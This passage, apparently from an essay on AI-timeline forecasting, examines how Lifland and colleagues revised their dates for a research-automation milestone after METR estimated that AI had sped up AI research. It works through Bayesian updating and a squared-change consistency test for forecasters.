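Filtering this way treats 1.7 as established, although METR would not have been surprised by a much smaller overall acceleration. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that the true figure is 1.7 or more, and thinks METR is ten times as likely to report a doubling if it is than if it isn't. The odds rise from 4 to 96 to 40 to 96, a probability of about 29%. The report would have to be 24 times as likely to bring the probability to 50%. A forecaster can reasonably raise the probability further by concluding that the model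 was wrong to begin with, but that is also a reason to distrust the dates it gives after filtering.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. They published within five days of METR's report and warned that their calculations might contain errors, but they thought it very unlikely that any error would change the overall result. All of them still considered 2027 the likely year for SAR.

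### Responsiveness or a model that fits anything

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the group moved its forecast dates several years later and then several years earlier. Sympathetic readers will conclude that the forecasters follow the evidence, while skeptics will suspect that the model can produce almost any date, depending on the forecasters' latest impression.

A change of direction is not a fault in itself. A forecaster who could tell in advance that the next revision would be toward an earlier date should already have made it. There is, however, a limit to how much a consistent forecaster should move overall. If someone first gives an event a probability *p*, the squares of all later changes, including the last one to 0 or 1, should on average add up to

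p × (1 − p)

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If the forecaster updates correctly, the squared changes in the forecast should add up to 0.24 on average by the time the outcome is known. If the later forecasts are 15%, 25%, 30% and 60%, the total so far is 0.165. The last change, to 100% or 0%, raises it to 0.325 if the milestone arrives and 0.525 if it doesn't. Either total would hint at overreaction, although a single sequence can exceed the average by chance. Nobody can run this test properly on the group's headline forecasts, because the milestone kept changing. The group could make the test possible by publishing the probability of one fixed event with every update.

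The reasons for the revisions are more informative than their direction. In December 2025 the forecasters moved their dates later, mainly because they came to expect less help from AI before full automation. METR's estimate contradicts that assumption. The model had also given the November result a low probability, so it made a testable prediction about the near-term speed of research, and that prediction now looks wrong.

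The skeptic has a better case about the milestone dates. Lifland's median for SAR was about 2030 in August, and the filtered model gives February 2027. Most of that difference comes from a single input, and METR can only estimate the overall acceleration behind that input as between 1.3 and 3. A model this sensitive can help work out what a measurement would imply, but it does little to narrow down the date until the measurements improve.

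Forecasters can also respond to the right evidence too late. thezvi argues that many people should have moved their dates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster progress all along. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. An outside estimate like METR's deserves more trust than a company's claims about itself, but it should not have come as a complete surprise.

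Progress through the end of 2027 would help decide between these readings. Anthropic's scores are now rising by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay. If AI is driving the acceleration and the effect compounds, they should rise noticeably faster in the second half of 2027 than in the first. If Anthropic was catching up on reasoning models, its scores should keep rising at about the same rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. Other companies also use AI heavily in their research, so their progress should speed up too if METR is right about the cause.

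The arrival of SAR would be strong evidence for the November forecast. A miss would count against the forecast less strongly, because events that are merely likely often don't happen, and because the forecast no longer applies if companies deliberately slow down. The forecasters could make a miss more informative by publishing now what acceleration they expect METR to find in mid-2027 and at the end of that year. If the measured acceleration is still about 1.7 in December 2027, they will have to say which assumption failed and what else changes when they correct it. If they move SAR to 2029 by adjusting a different parameter, that would support the skeptic.
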